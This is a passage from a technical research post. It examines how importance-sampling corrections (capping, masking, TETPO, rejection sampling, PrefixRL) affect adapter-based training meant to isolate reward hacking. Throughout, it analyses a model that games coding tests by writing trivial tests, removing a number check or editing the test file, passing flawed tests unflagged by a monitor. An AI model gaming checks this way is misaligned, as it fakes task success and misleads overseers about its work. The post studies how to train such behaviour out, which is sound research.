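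**Cumulative weights** multiply the ratios up to and including the current token. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes them to correct for everything that led to a token without adding variance from later tokens. They weight the text of the hack properly, but the reward still depends on how the full model finished. If the full model tries two combinations, gives up and hacks, the two attempts keep a weight of 1 and share the credit for passing the test, even though the ablated model would have been less likely to finish that way.

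**The geometric mean** takes the $T$-th root of the product, so it doesn't grow or shrink systematically with length. This avoids what Li calls the length trap. If every token's ratio is 1.1, the product is 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 13,800 after 100, so a fixed limit on the product removes long answers even when each of their tokens is as close to the updated policy as those in short answers.

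GSPO, a variant of GRPO, clips this mean. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues tested both methods on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with rollouts 32 updates old. GSPO averaged 39.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO. But averaging can hide a large mismatch at one decisive token. Li gives 0.999 to 1.001 as a typical range for accepting a rollout by its geometric mean. The hack above falls outside that range in a 1,000-token rollout, but would fall inside it in a rollout of 2,200 tokens or more.

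### Limiting extreme weights

Truncation replaces $w$ with $\min(w, C)$, where $C$ is a cap. Li gives typical caps of 2 to 10 for whole rollouts and 1.5 to 5 for tokens. This reduces the variance but biases the update towards the rollout policy's behaviour. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident in a token, which leaves less bias on low-confidence tokens than a single cap. This method scored best among those compared on three models.

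The effect of capping the weights on an adapter's gap depends on which model samples. If the full model samples and $h$ is 0.9, honest rollouts have a weight of 10 and hacks have 0. A cap of 2 reduces every honest rollout's weight equally, so it changes only the size of the update. If the ablated model samples, with the earlier hack rates of 1% for the ablated model and 50% for the full model, the same cap cuts each hack's weight from 50 to 2. Hacks then carry about 4% of the total weight instead of half. A developer might prefer this biased version because it keeps most of the benefit of sampling from the ablated model.

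Masking discards a rollout whose weight exceeds the cap. Li recommends it for severe mismatch, where the highest-weight samples may be garbage. With full-model rollouts, the highest-weight samples are the honest ones. At a hack rate of 0.9, a cap of 5 would discard all the honest samples, leaving only hacks, which would have zero weight.

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues instead raise every weight in a group to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Their method, TETPO, picks the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the effective sample size above a target. It averaged 44.4% in the comparison above, where the next best method averaged 42.3%.

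For an adapter, though, a low effective sample size may be correct. Suppose a group has one honest rollout of weight 10 and 15 hacks of weight 0.1 each. The hacks carry 13% of the weight, and the effective size is 1.3. To raise it to 8, half the group, TETPO would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.41, which would stabilise training but give the hacks 70% of the weight.

Another option is to keep the weights unchanged and lower the learning rate when they are uneven. Huang and colleagues multiply the learning rate by the square root of the effective fraction, relative to its on-policy value, and combine this with the baseline given earlier. Training stayed stable with rollouts up to 128 updates old. On a long tool-use task, the method matched the accuracy of training without stale rollouts 2.5 times faster. It wouldn't bring hacks back into the update, but at a hack rate of 99% the learning rate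 would fall to a tenth and stay there as long as the full model kept hacking.

### Rejecting rollouts or tokens

Rejection sampling accepts a rollout with probability $w/M$, where $w$ is the rollout's weight and $M$ is the largest possible weight. The accepted rollouts follow the updated policy's distribution exactly, so they need no weights. In the simplest case with full-model rollouts, this accepts every honest rollout and rejects every hack, so it leaves as few honest rollouts as weighting does.

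Mallen suggested repairing recontextualization with a different kind of rejection, which discards any rollout that is too unlikely under the inoculation prompt. For adapters, the ablated model would generate the rollouts, and the developer would discard any that are too unlikely under the full model. This is meant to remove hacks that the forget adapter can't account for, since the retain adapter might learn them.

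It is hard to choose a rule that separates those hacks from honest work. Suppose the full model writes trivial tests 90% of the time and otherwise behaves like the ablated model, which occasionally removes the number check. Removing the check is then ten times less likely under the full model than under the ablated one, but so is every honest solution, so no cutoff on the ratio of the two probabilities can separate them. A cutoff on the probability itself would discard long or unusual solutions. Mallen offered the idea as something to try, and no results seem to exist.

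Selective Importance Sampling, which Li and colleagues propose in their paper on off-policy tokens, applies the rejection test to each token. It finds the largest ratio $M_t$ among the likely tokens at that position and accepts the actual token, whose ratio is $w_t$, with probability $w_t/M_t$. An accepted token gets a weight of 1, while a rejected token stays in the update with its usual weight $w_t$.

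On mathematics, the method raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.1% to 52.6% with GRPO and made each training step about 1% longer. It still improved accuracy when the researchers reused each batch of rollouts for up to 16 updates, though accuracy fell with reuse with or without the method.

The accepted tokens do follow the updated policy, but mixing them with weighted rejected tokens is not exact. The expected contribution of a token with ratio $w$ is its correct contribution multiplied by

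$$1 + \frac{1-w}{M_t}$$

This is close to 1 when the policies are close. In the adapter example, where the full model samples and the only options are the honest token and the hack token, $M_t$ is 9. The honest token has the largest ratio, so the test always accepts it, but with a weight of 1 instead of 9. Its contribution is therefore a ninth of what it should be, while the hack token's is about 10% too large. The two tokens contribute about equally, although the ablated model would choose the honest token nine times as often. This is still better than plain clipping, which gives an honest success no credit at that token.

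### PrefixRL

Setlur and colleagues avoid weights. Their method, PrefixRL, takes a correct solution from another source, gives its opening to the model being trained, and lets the model write the rest. The update covers only the tokens the model wrote, so the model never trains directly on the opening.

The PrefixRL experiments used 1,000 hard mathematics problems, each with one correct solution cut at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length to make openings. Training also included the problems without an opening. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the compute of the strongest alternative, which first imitated the correct solutions and then used reinforcement learning. PrefixRL's final reward was more than three times as high. Openings written by Qwen3-4B worked about as well for a Llama model as the Llama model's own, so the method can work despite a large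 gap between policies. Training on the correct solutions with importance weights instead gave some tokens weights of around 0.001, and training became unstable and collapsed.

Setlur and colleagues also prove that any policy that is optimal on their combined set of problems is optimal on the original ones. They assume that every opening comes from a correct solution and that the model can represent a policy that would reproduce all of those solutions.

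If a developer took openings from the full model's successful rollouts, those rollouts would be "correct" only in the sense that they passed the flawed test and the monitor didn't flag them. An opening might stop just after the full model had decided to remove the number check. The ablated model would not train on that decision, but it would earn reward for completing the hack. Setlur and colleagues found that training only on problems with openings also improved performance on the same problems without them, so a habit of completing hacks might also carry over to problems without openings. Their models could abandon a strategy suggested by the opening, such as using a particular theorem, when another worked better, but the ablated model would have little incentive to abandon a hack that always passes.

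Using the openings the other way round looks more promising. The ablated model could begin an honest attempt, and the full model could finish it and train on the part it wrote, with both adapters on. This would bring honest work back into the full model's rollouts when hacks have replaced it, without any importance weights. The forget adapter would also keep learning from the full model's hacks on prompts without an opening. Nobody seems to have tested this. The full model could still edit the test file at the end, so the opening would have to solve enough of the problem that finishing it honestly was about as easy as hacking.
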